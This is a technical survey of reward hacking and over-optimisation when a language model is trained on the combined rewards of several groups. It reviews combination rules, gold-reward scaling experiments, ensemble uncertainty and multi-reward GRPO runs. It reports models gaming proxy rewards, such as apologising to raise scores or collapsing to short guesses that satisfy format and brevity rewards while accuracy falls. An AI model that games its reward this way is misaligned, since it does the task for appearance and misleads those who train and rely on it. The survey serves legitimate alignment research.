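# Over-optimisation and reward hacking when a language model is trained on the combined rewards of several groups

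## How the combined reward is produced and what it means to over-optimise it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that its answers suit the people who rate them. Most versions use one pool of ratings and one learned score. In a newer line of work, researchers learn a separate score for each of several groups, such as the populations of different countries, and train a single model on a combination of those scores. Training can then raise the combined score without serving the groups any better, which researchers call reward hacking. This can happen through errors in the learned scores or through the arithmetic that combines them.

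### From ratings to a trained model

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, lay out the usual pipeline. Developers start with supervised fine-tuning, in which a pre-trained model learns to imitate good example answers; the result serves as the reference model. They then sample two answers to the same prompt, ask people which is better, and fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number r. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties those numbers to choices:

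P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂)))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should therefore win about 73 per cent of their comparisons. In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to new prompts. The reward model scores these answers, known as rollouts, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy to produce more answers like those that scored well.

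The score only approximates what people want. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, a 2026 paper on reward models that adapt during training, shows a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A policy trained on that model can easily raise its score by apologising. Developers therefore penalise the policy for drifting away from the reference model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically.

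A single reward model also hides disagreement between groups. When Chakraborty and colleagues pooled simulated raters from two groups in a ratio of ten to one, the model predicted the larger group's choices with 71.6 per cent accuracy and the smaller group's with 42 per cent, which is worse than chance. This is the practical reason for giving each group its own reward model.

### One round of federated training

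In federated RLHF each group keeps its preference data and sends the server only scores or model updates. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF*, built a system that shares scores. Their groups are countries, and their prompts are multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys, such as whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union. A round goes like this:

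1. The server runs the current policy on a batch of questions. In one version of the task the policy writes a number for every answer option, estimating how popular that option is. The server sends the questions and the policy's answers to all the groups.
2. Each group feeds them to a small local predictor called PluralLLM, which estimates what share of the group would choose each option. This predictor is the group reward model.
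3. The group compares the two sets of shares, turns their closeness into a score, and returns the score to the server.
4. The server, which now holds one score per group for every rollout, merges them into a single number and uses that number for a PPO update. The updated policy writes the next batch.

In the follow-up system described in *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), the local predictors stay frozen while the policy changes every round, so the policy can exploit a predictor's errors for the whole run. The server receives scores but no preference data, so it cannot look up the examples behind an odd-looking score.

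In another design, the groups train model parameters locally and send the updates to the server, which requires more communication. The server then merges parameters, so there may be no single number per rollout that measures all the groups' approval. The combination rules below apply to the design in which groups share scores.

### The objective and the combination rules

Srewa and colleagues write the training objective as

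maximise over π:  E[ Agg(r₁, …, r_N) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, π_ref the reference model, r_i the score from group i, and β the price of drifting. The expectation runs over prompts and the policy's answers. Agg is the combination rule, and its output is the combined reward. The fixed rules are simple: average takes the mean of the N scores, max takes the highest and min the lowest. (Adaptive rules, which change the groups' weights as training goes on, need a discussion of their own.)

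Take two possible answers to one prompt, with invented scores from three groups:

| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Max | Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Training on the average or the max pushes the policy towards A. Training on the min pushes it towards B.

All three rules belong to one family, which Park and colleagues set out in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024):

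Agg_α(r) = (1/α) · log( (1/N) · Σ exp(α · r_i) )

At α = 0 the combined reward is the plain average. It approaches the max as α goes to infinity and the min as α goes to negative infinity. For answer A, the combined reward is 0.40 at α = −10, 0.57 at −1, 0.63 at 1 and 0.80 at 10. When scores lie between 0 and 1, an α of 1 or −1 hardly differs from averaging.

When group i's score r_i changes slightly, the combined reward changes by a fraction of that amount. This fraction, the group's influence, is exp(α·r_i) divided by the sum of that expression over all groups. For answer A, each group has a third of the influence under the average, but group 3 has 95 per cent of it at α = −10. If group 3's reward model slightly overrates answer A, the combined reward is therefore too high by a third of the error under the average and by nearly all of it at α = −10.

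Park and colleagues recommend the family because it satisfies fairness axioms from social choice theory. One of these is the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which moving some benefit from a better-off party to a worse-off one should not count as a loss. The principle can hold only when α is zero or negative, because a positive α gives unequal scores a higher combined reward than equal scores with the same mean.

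"Min" also has two meanings in this literature, and they can give very different results. Srewa and colleagues take the lowest group score separately for each rollout. Chakraborty and colleagues average each group's reward over all prompts, then try to raise the lowest average, called the worst-group score. Suppose two groups score one answer 1 and 0, and the next answer 0 and 1. The per-rollout minimum is 0 for both answers, but each group averages 0.5, so the worst-group score is 0.5.

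### What counts as hacking

The proxy reward is whatever training measures, and the target is what training is meant to achieve. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high proxy reward but does worse on the target than an available alternative. Over-optimisation is continuing to train after increases in the proxy reward stop improving performance on the target. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Wang, Tian and colleagues point out that a language model learns to look good under evaluation, so the failure seldom looks like collapse.

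Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the expected proxy reward of a policy and J₂(π) for its expected true reward. The two rewards form a hackable pair if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, some change of policy increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each worth one point when clean. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, while the true values are 1 and 2. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom never produces this reversal, even though it ignores the kitchen.

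Such harmless proxies are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include every small variation around some policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the target does, or if the proxy or the target is constant. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state, and two non-constant linear functions that never order two points in a region in opposite ways must order all points the same way. When the set of policies is finite, useful unhackable proxies do exist, under a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) has since corrected. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, but add that this is far from a guarantee that training will find the bad policy.

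Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan propose a narrower test for reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They start from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a base policy, and count the optimised policy as reward hacking only if it earns less true reward than the base policy. When a run goes on too long, the policy's true reward can fall from its peak but stay above that of the base policy (here, the starting model). That policy is over-optimised, and an earlier checkpoint would have served people better, but it does not count as reward hacking under this test.

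### The gold-reward experiments

Observing over-optimisation requires the true score throughout training, which is expensive to obtain from human raters. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They held back a tenth of these pairs and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

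They did this in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy untouched, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b for constants fitted separately for each method, they found that the gold score followed

best-of-n:  R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

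reinforcement learning:  R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, while the proxy score keeps climbing. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues trace the decline mostly to answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random noise in the scores does less damage because it makes the gain smaller than the scores predict but doesn't turn it into a loss. The gold score declined less with larger proxy models, but proxies of every size barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A KL penalty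 acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so a safe distance for one method cannot be applied to the other.

Later work supports this rise and fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites the same inverted U in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. For a class of sampling methods that includes best-of-n, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which the true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation increases. The location of the proxy's errors matters more than their average size. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a proxy that is wrong about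 the very best answers can look acceptable at small KL and then lose its advantage rapidly as KL grows.

The account of how the amount of data matters has changed most. Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the number of comparisons, but Aouad and colleagues propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget. They repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the predicted dependence on M fitted well. For their smallest proxies, a plain log M fitted almost as well, so the exact exponent is less certain than the slow growth. In practice, the useful KL budget rises only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 600 to 300,000 adds about six units of KL. These experiments used best-of-n and a mathematical idealisation of KL-penalised training,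 without human labels or actual policy training.

Both studies optimised one proxy at a time, so extending their findings to several groups is an inference. It is a worrying one because a federated policy has a single KL distance from its starting point, and a distance at which a large group's reward model is still reliable may be too far for the reward model of a group with little data.

*Better Call Reward* (October 2026), a study of a legal reasoning model, shows the pattern with actual correct answers in place of a gold model. Between training steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.500 to 0.333, or 14 fewer correct answers. The model's behaviour changed even though the logged KL at step 45 was still below 0.01. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' warning that small, well-aimed changes to a policy can alter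 its behaviour a great deal.

### Hacked according to which target?

With one group, the target is obvious, even if nobody can measure it well. With several, somebody has to decide how to weigh a gain for one group against a loss for another. A utilitarian target is the sum or average of the groups' real approval. An egalitarian target, which Chakraborty and colleagues adopt, is the real approval of the group that fares worst.

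Even if the reward models scored answers A and B in the table exactly right, whether a policy counts as hacked can depend on the target. A policy might start by giving answers like B and, after training on the average, give answers like A. The utilitarian target then rises from 0.55 to 0.60, so training has worked by that measure. The egalitarian target falls from 0.55 to 0.30, so by that measure the policy is hacked, even under the narrower test of Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan.

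Chakraborty and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Tulu 2, with a single reward model fitted to two groups in a ratio of six to one. GPT-4 then compared its answers with those of the original model on behalf of each group. The trained model won 58.1 per cent of comparisons for the larger group and 46.7 per cent for the smaller, an average of 52.4. Parity is 50, so the trained model is better than the original by a utilitarian standard, which uses the average, but worse by an egalitarian one, which uses the lower score. With only 50 test prompts, the smaller group's shortfall could be chance, and pooling the groups' ratings is not quite the same as averaging their scores.

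Anyone who claims that a multi-group run was or was not hacked has to state the target before seeing the results, because otherwise almost any outcome can pass as the intended one. The remedy also depends on the target. More preference data can correct a reward model that misjudges its group, but averaging the rewards will not protect the worst-off group however much data is collected.

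## Training the group reward models: where exploitable errors come from

A policy can exploit only the errors in its reward models, and many of those errors come from how researchers trained the models. PluralLLM, which produces the group scores in the federated experiments by Srewa and colleagues, is a useful example because it combines local data with a shared network. Some of its errors are specific to that design, but others would arise in almost any set of group reward models.

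### How PluralLLM predicts a group's answers

PluralLLM uses a network that *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) introduced for groups that can supply only a few answers. The network is a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, with six layers. A separate language model, Alpaca-7B, first converts each question, together with one answer option, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The transformer receives the embeddings of some options and the share of the group that chose each one, and predicts the shares for other questions. A final step rescales the predictions so that the shares for each question add up to one.

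To train the network, Zhao and colleagues repeatedly picked a group, split its answers at random into examples and targets, and adjusted the network to predict the targets from the examples. After training on enough groups, the network can predict a group's answer to one question from its answers to others. It gets no label identifying the group. When they added a description of the group to the input, the alignment score on US survey data, where 1 is a perfect match, fell from 0.946 to 0.926.

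Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *PluralLLM*, trained this network without collecting the groups' answers in one place. They used federated averaging. In each round, every group trains the current network on its own data and sends the new parameters θ_g to the server, which averages them:

θ = Σ p_g · θ_g,  where p_g = |D_g| / Σ |D_h|

Here |D_g| is the size of group g's dataset, so a group with twice as much data has twice the weight. The server sends the averaged network back and the next round begins.

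The federated version scored about 4 per cent higher than a centrally trained one on groups left out of training. It converged after 634 rounds, while the central version took 1,180 epochs (passes over the groups). The researchers describe this as 46 per cent faster, but each federated round included six local epochs, so the federated version did not necessarily need less computation.

Srewa and colleagues explain that the frozen predictors in *APPA* are all copies of one global network, and that each group supplies a few examples from its own data whenever it needs a prediction. Two groups get different predictions for a question only because their examples differ. Srewa and colleagues had earlier described the predictor as fully local, but although it runs locally and receives local examples, its parameters are the same for every group.

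The survey task limits what a policy can gain from a bad prediction, because the score only measures closeness to the shares that PluralLLM predicts. Suppose that 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a group actually choose the three options on a scale, but PluralLLM predicts 60, 30 and 10. One scoring formula in *APPA* measures how far the policy's shares would have to move along the scale to match the prediction. Under that formula, the correct answer scores 0.90 and a copy of the mistake scores 1. Training for this group alone would teach the policy the mistake, but would not push it further from the truth than PluralLLM's prediction is.

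Reward models for free text are easier to exploit because they score the policy's own wording, and the policy can keep finding wording that they overrate. Zhao and colleagues explain how to adapt their predictor to free text but leave testing the adaptation to future work.

### Where the errors come from

Each country in the Global Attitudes data answered only some of the questions, so many combinations of group and question have no real answer. PluralLLM predicts the missing answers from the group's answers to other questions. Mistakes in these predictions are especially hard to catch because there are no real answers to compare them with. Zhao and colleagues warn that even real answers may come from a survey sample that doesn't represent the whole group, and all their data were in English.

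A group with little data has little influence on the shared network. If four groups have 1,000 answers each and a fifth has 100, the fifth gets 2.4 per cent of the weight in each average. The network will mostly learn which opinions go together in the larger groups. Suppose people in the small group combine religious conservatism with left-wing economics, and no large group does. The network may then predict from their religious views that they are right-wing on economics.

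Training a separate model on the small group's answers avoids this, but 15 or 20 examples may be too few. Zhao and colleagues trained one reward model per group on that many, and this approach did worse than fine-tuning the language model on the same examples. They suspect overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples instead of learning a general pattern.

Summary figures can hide a badly predicted group. Srewa and colleagues report that PluralLLM has a fairness index close to 1, its maximum. The index is 1 / (1 + CoV²), where CoV is the standard deviation of the groups' alignment scores divided by their mean. Four groups scoring 0.9 and one scoring 0.6 would still give an index of 0.98.

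Responses unlike the training data, which Gao and colleagues blamed for most over-optimisation, are another source of error. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, derive a bound on the error that holds with a chosen probability:

|r*(x, y) − r̂(x, y)| ≤ b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e) + constant

Here r* is the true reward, r̂ is the predicted reward, and e is the reward model's last-layer embedding of prompt x and response y. The factor b depends on the training data and the chosen probability. The matrix M is λI + Σ e eᵀ, summed over the training responses, where λ is a small constant that keeps M invertible.

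Suppose, to simplify the bound, that λ is 1 and that every training embedding has length 1 and points along one of several perpendicular directions. For a response in a direction that appeared 99 times, the first term is b/√100, or 0.1b. For a response in a direction that never appeared, the term is b, ten times as large. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, so the formula is safer for ranking responses than as a guarantee. It did track the real error in a simulation with known true rewards. If groups train separate reward models, a response can resemble the training data of one group's model but not another's.

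Reward models that do equally well on test data can score unfamiliar responses differently. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five versions of a language model that differed only in their random seed, then trained five reward models from each. For any given task and model size, all 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, they ranked different responses first more than half the time. Models from the same run agreed more often, but partly because they overrated the same responses.

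Reward models shared some errors even when they were pretrained separately. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat assistant on the average of five separately pretrained reward models, and the share of its answers containing lists rose to about half. In the preference data, lists appeared in only about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected answers.

PluralLLM's groups share even more than the reward models Eisenstein and colleagues studied, because they use the same embedding model, Alpaca-7B, and the same trained parameters. If Alpaca-7B gives two opposite answer options nearly identical embeddings, the predictions for every group can be wrong at the same time. This is an inference from PluralLLM's design, since Eisenstein and colleagues did not study separate groups.

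Combining accurate reward models can still give misleading results if their scales have different zero points. A Bradley–Terry model learns only from the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to all its scores for that prompt changes none of its predictions. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the minimum or median of several such models is therefore meaningless. They fix the zero point with a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero. Without such a fix, a group whose model happened to give low scores would always supply the minimum, however well the policy served that group. The scores in *APPA* avoid the problem because they all measure closeness on a scale from 0 to 1.

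### Error or real disagreement?

Researchers often look for errors by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and checking where they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five on identical data with different random seeds. All five estimate the same quantity, so when they disagree, at least one must be wrong. One method in the study reduced over-optimisation by subtracting from the reward a penalty proportional to the variance of the five scores.

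Five group reward models also produce five scores, but each score estimates a different quantity. Write group i's score as v_i + e_i, where v_i is the group's real approval and e_i the error. If the errors are independent, with mean zero and equal variance, then on average

variance of the scores = variance of the v_i + variance of the errors

If two group reward models score an answer 0.9 and 0.3, both models could be accurate and the groups could really disagree. It could also be that both groups would give the answer 0.6 and each model is wrong by 0.3. A variance penalty lowers the combined reward equally in both cases. When the disagreement is real, the penalty steers the policy away from answers that divide the groups, which may be a defensible aim but doesn't correct any error in the reward models.

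Taking the minimum score also means something different with group models than with an ensemble. Coste and colleagues explain that in an ensemble, the minimum protects against exploitation as long as at least one member does not overestimate the reward. With group models, the lowest score may come from an accurate model of a group that dislikes the answer, so it is not evidence that another group's high score is wrong.

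Disagreement between individual raters is just as ambiguous. Research reviewed in *Hidden Consensus* (2026) shows that it can reflect unclear wording or different values as well as mistakes. Uncertainty is called epistemic if more data would reduce it, and aleatoric if it comes from ambiguity or noise in the data. *RewardUQ* (2026) attributes the epistemic uncertainty of reward models to training on a finite dataset.

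*AERO* (2026) describes a standard way to separate the two in an ensemble. It starts with the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction and subtracts the average uncertainty of the individual members:

disagreement between models = H(average of the p_k) − average of the H(p_k)

Here p_k is member k's predicted probability that people will prefer the first of two responses, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that peaks at 1 bit when the probability is 50 per cent. If two members both predict that people will be split 50–50, each term is 1 bit and the difference is zero. If one predicts 90 per cent and the other 10, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0.47. The difference of 0.53 bits measures the disagreement between the models.

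Other researchers measure people's disagreement directly. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses datasets with several ratings per comparison to train a reward model that predicts a spread as well as a mean. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the spread across an ensemble and the spread across human annotations, and discounts the reward for both. It assumes that the annotations are noisy readings of a single reward. That assumption fails when groups have different values, and the discount would then fall most heavily on the answers they dispute.

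These ideas suggest that each group could train its own ensemble. The spread of scores within a group's ensemble would then indicate error, while the spread between the groups' average scores would mostly reflect different values, apart from any errors that a group's whole ensemble shares. Each group would have to send the server both a score and a spread for each rollout, because the server cannot separate error from disagreement using the score alone. PluralLLM's network is small enough to make training several copies practical, but copies that all rely on Alpaca-7B would still share its errors.

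### One hundred equally good responses

An invented example shows how the type of error determines which combination rule is vulnerable. The policy writes 100 responses to one prompt, and each of five groups scores them with its own reward model. Each response's true value to every group is 0, and the errors in the scores are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Best-of-n sampling keeps the response with the highest combined reward. This is fairly mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of about 3.6 by the usual formula, log n − (n − 1)/n.

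| Rule | Winner's expected score | Typical response's score | Gain from error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 2.51 | 0 | 2.51 |
| Average of five | 1.12 | 0 | 1.12 |
| Max of five | 3.04 | 1.16 | 1.87 |
| Min of five | 0.36 | −1.16 | 1.52 |

Each figure is rounded separately. The winners' scores can't be compared directly, because even for an ordinary response the highest of five scores is usually above 0 and the lowest is usually below it. Subtracting the typical score makes them comparable. A real improvement of one point for every group would raise the score by one point under any of the rules, so the last column shows how large a real improvement would raise the score as much as the errors do. Averaging does best here because independent errors partly cancel. The max has the highest winning score, but it is less vulnerable to this kind of error than a single model.

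Now suppose one of the 100 responses is bad, but four of the models give it ordinary scores around 0 and the fifth gives it +10. Taking the max selects it almost every time. Taking the average gives it a score of about 2, well above the usual winning score of 1.12, and selects it more than 97 per cent of the time. To bring it level with the usual winner, the other four models would each have to score it about 1.1 points lower. The min is unaffected by the +10, and taking it selects the bad response about 2 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for any other response.

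The max works better than the min when a model scores a good response far too low. Suppose one response is three points better than the rest for every group, but one model gives it −10. The response loses under the min. Its average is about 0.4, which is usually too low to win. The faulty score doesn't affect the max, so the response usually wins under that rule.

No rule is safest against every error, and none of them helps when all five models make the same errors. The five scores for each response are then identical, so the average, max and min all return the same number, and the gain from error is 2.51 whichever rule the server uses. In between, if the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, the gain under averaging is

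2.51 · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/5)

At ρ = 0.5 this is 1.94, and adding groups would never bring it below 1.77. When every group runs a copy of the same frozen network, as in PluralLLM, adding groups may do little to cancel that network's errors.

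## Averaging the scores: how easy rewards crowd out hard ones

Averaging reduces the effect of independent errors in the reward models, but it also lets gains on some scores offset losses on others, even when every reward model is exactly right. If a response gains 0.1 with each of four groups and loses 0.3 with a fifth, the average still rises by 0.02.

The best evidence on compensation comes from experiments that combined rewards for different qualities of an answer, such as correctness and brevity, rather than rewards from different groups of people. The researchers had the correct answers, so they could measure the damage.

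### Different answers, same number

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) call it profile aliasing when a fixed weighted sum gives different sets of scores the same total. Suppose a maths answer can earn one point each for being correct, well formatted and short enough. An answer that meets only one of these criteria scores 1, whichever one it meets. The training algorithm receives only the total, so it treats all such answers alike.

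Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), whose name refers to groups of rollouts, not people. The policy writes several rollouts for one prompt, and the algorithm gives each an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the set) / standard deviation of the set

A positive advantage makes similar responses more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out that converting total rewards into advantages discards further information. With two rollouts and two yes-or-no rewards, totals of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, although a response that earns both rewards should count for more.

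### A maths model that stopped solving problems

Yuan and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 maths problems. They gave equal weight to three rewards, each between 0 and 1. The accuracy reward checked the final answer, and the format reward required a tagged block of reasoning followed by a tagged answer. The length reward was 1 up to 2,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) and fell to 0 at 3,000, where generation stopped.

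Between training steps 35 and 40, the sum of the rewards rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together therefore rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of a possible 2, about four times the drop in accuracy. Responses also became much shorter, although a 2,000-token answer already received the full length reward. A likely reason is that a long answer may hit the limit before it closes its tags and so lose both the format and length rewards, while a short answer avoids that risk even if it is wrong.

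On three sets of test problems, training lowered average accuracy from 55.9 to 37.5 per cent. The format score rose from 25.6 to 94.4 and the length score from 56.4 to 94.2, so the mean of all three rose from 46.0 to 75.4. For anyone who really valued the three qualities equally, this run would be a success. Yuan and colleagues propose adapting the weights during training, which raised accuracy to 60.7 per cent but raised the equally weighted mean to only 66.8.

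Equal weights did not always reduce accuracy. The accuracy of a weaker starting model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, rose from 8.5 to 15.9 per cent. In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered questions from retrieved passages and earned rewards for correctness and for citations. On one dataset its correctness score fell from 21.7 to 14.8 while its citation score rose from 38.9 to 71.7, but on the other both scores rose. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

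### Why recovery is hard

The maths policy could still have scored higher by solving problems, since an answer that satisfies the format and length rules scores 3 if it is correct and 2 if it is wrong. *Goldilocks RL* (2026), a paper on choosing training problems of the right difficulty, proves that once an added reward is constant, GRPO's advantages are the same as those from correctness alone. Saturated format and length rewards would therefore not prevent recovery if correct rollouts kept appearing.

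Correct rollouts had become rare, however. Yuan and colleagues drew eight rollouts per prompt. If all problems were equally hard, the share of sets with no correct answer would be 9 per cent at an accuracy of 0.258 and 47 per cent at 0.090. Real problems vary in difficulty, so both figures would be higher. A set without a correct answer provides no reward signal favouring correct reasoning. Even a correct answer may not help, because one that breaks the format rule scores 2, the same as a wrong answer that follows both rules.

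### Why training favours the easier reward

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, prove that this kind of takeover can be the expected result of training. Their model has a primary reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary reward, such as brevity. A response either earns each reward or does not. The policy chooses among three kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Earns both | Auxiliary only | Primary only | Neither |
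|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary-favouring | η | 1 − η | 0 | 0 |
| Primary-favouring | η | 0 | (1 − η)ρ | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |
| Null | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The entries are probabilities. η measures how compatible the rewards are, and ρ is the chance that an attempt at the primary reward succeeds when it does not earn both rewards. The auxiliary reward is easier in the sense that the behaviour favouring it always earns it.

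Theorem 1 gives conditions under which the probability of the auxiliary-favouring behaviour tends to 1, wherever the policy starts. The rule for combining the two rewards must treat them alike, never fall when a reward rises, and give more for one success than for none, as the average does. The theorem also assumes that η and ρ are below 1, that each set contains at least two rollouts, and that the policy follows the expected GRPO update exactly, without sampling noise or a KL penalty.

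The proof compares the two behaviours case by case. Both earn both rewards with the same probability, so those cases cancel. In the remaining cases, the auxiliary-favouring behaviour always earns one reward, and the primary-favouring behaviour does so only with probability ρ. If f is the combination rule, the difference in expected combined reward is

(1 − η)(1 − ρ) · [f(one success) − f(no success)]

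This is positive whenever η and ρ are below 1. A response's GRPO advantage never falls when its own reward rises, so the auxiliary-favouring behaviour has the higher expected advantage whatever the policy's current mix of behaviours. The null behaviour disappears first, and the auxiliary-favouring behaviour then displaces the primary-favouring one.

Early training can look healthy even when the policy later collapses. Li and colleagues calculated a case with ρ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, in which the policy starts with the primary-favouring behaviour 45 per cent of the time, the auxiliary-favouring behaviour 5 per cent and the null behaviour 50 per cent. The expected average reward is 0.505 for the primary-favouring behaviour and 0.55 for the auxiliary-favouring one. The primary-favouring behaviour becomes more common at first because it earns more than the null behaviour, but the auxiliary-favouring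 behaviour later takes over, reaching 99 per cent after 10,235 updates. In another case the takeover needs about a million updates, so the theorem does not imply that every practical run will last long enough to collapse.

### What happened in real training runs

Li and colleagues then trained language models on difficult maths problems for 500 steps. In one setting, the auxiliary reward went to any response under 200 tokens. In another, it went to any negative final answer, although only about 5 per cent of correct answers were negative. The table gives pass@4, the share of held-out problems for which at least one of four responses was correct.

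| Training reward | 1.7B model, brevity | 1.7B model, negative answers | 4B model, brevity | 4B model, negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Average | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Each reward normalised, then summed | 0.151 | 0.033 | 0.217 | 0.021 |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 auxiliary | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |

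When the rewards were averaged and included one for brevity, Qwen3-4B's responses shrank to an average of nine tokens, just enough for an answer template and a guess. A single response was correct 20.7 per cent of the time, and using four responses barely improved on that, which suggests that the model mostly repeated the same guess.

This policy still solved more problems than the untrained model, so it would not count as reward hacking under the test that Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proposed, with correctness as the true reward. But it did much worse than a policy trained on correctness alone. The policy rewarded for negative answers did better than neither the untrained model nor the policy trained on correctness alone.

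The collapse also appeared in programming. When Li and colleagues averaged a reward for passing all tests with one for running in under 60 milliseconds, pass@4 on the 4B model fell from 0.459 before training to 0.350. Training on correctness alone raised it to 0.593. Correctness was also low when they averaged three rewards, for correctness, brevity and negative answers. The 4B model then gave short, negative answers almost every time and was right 1.8 per cent of the time.

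One method in the study happens to test whether the policy can recover once the easy reward is removed. It raised the weight on the auxiliary reward while fewer than half the responses earned it, and lowered the weight once more than half did. The weight reached zero within about twenty steps, leaving correctness as the only reward. When the auxiliary reward was for brevity, the 4B model still ended with a pass@4 of 0.222. Removing the easy reward came too late because the policy had already stopped producing the reasoning that correctness requires.

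Some runs did better. Two Llama models trained with the same method and a brevity reward kept their accuracy above 0.6. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the average of correctness and brevity collapsed to nine-token responses early on, then rebounded and oscillated. Its final accuracy was 0.579, compared with 0.708 when trained on correctness alone. When the auxiliary reward was for negative answers, the same model did about as well as with correctness-only training for most of the run, but its accuracy then fell to 0.044.

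A KL penalty did not solve the problem in the smaller Qwen models. With a coefficient of 0.01 they collapsed anyway, and with a coefficient of 1 they learned almost nothing.

### Why smaller weights often fail

Liu and colleagues found that a model often maximises a much easier reward whatever its weight, so giving that reward less weight may not solve the problem. Li and colleagues tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the 1.7B model with negative answers. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly 100 per cent negative answers.

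The cause is GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If none of eight rollouts is correct and one earns the auxiliary reward, the rewards are seven zeros and one 0.5 with a weight of 0.5, or seven zeros and one 0.1 with a weight of 0.1. The division removes this difference in scale, so the successful rollout gets an advantage of √7, about 2.65, in both cases. The weight matters only when the set also contains a correct answer, and on hard problems most sets do not.

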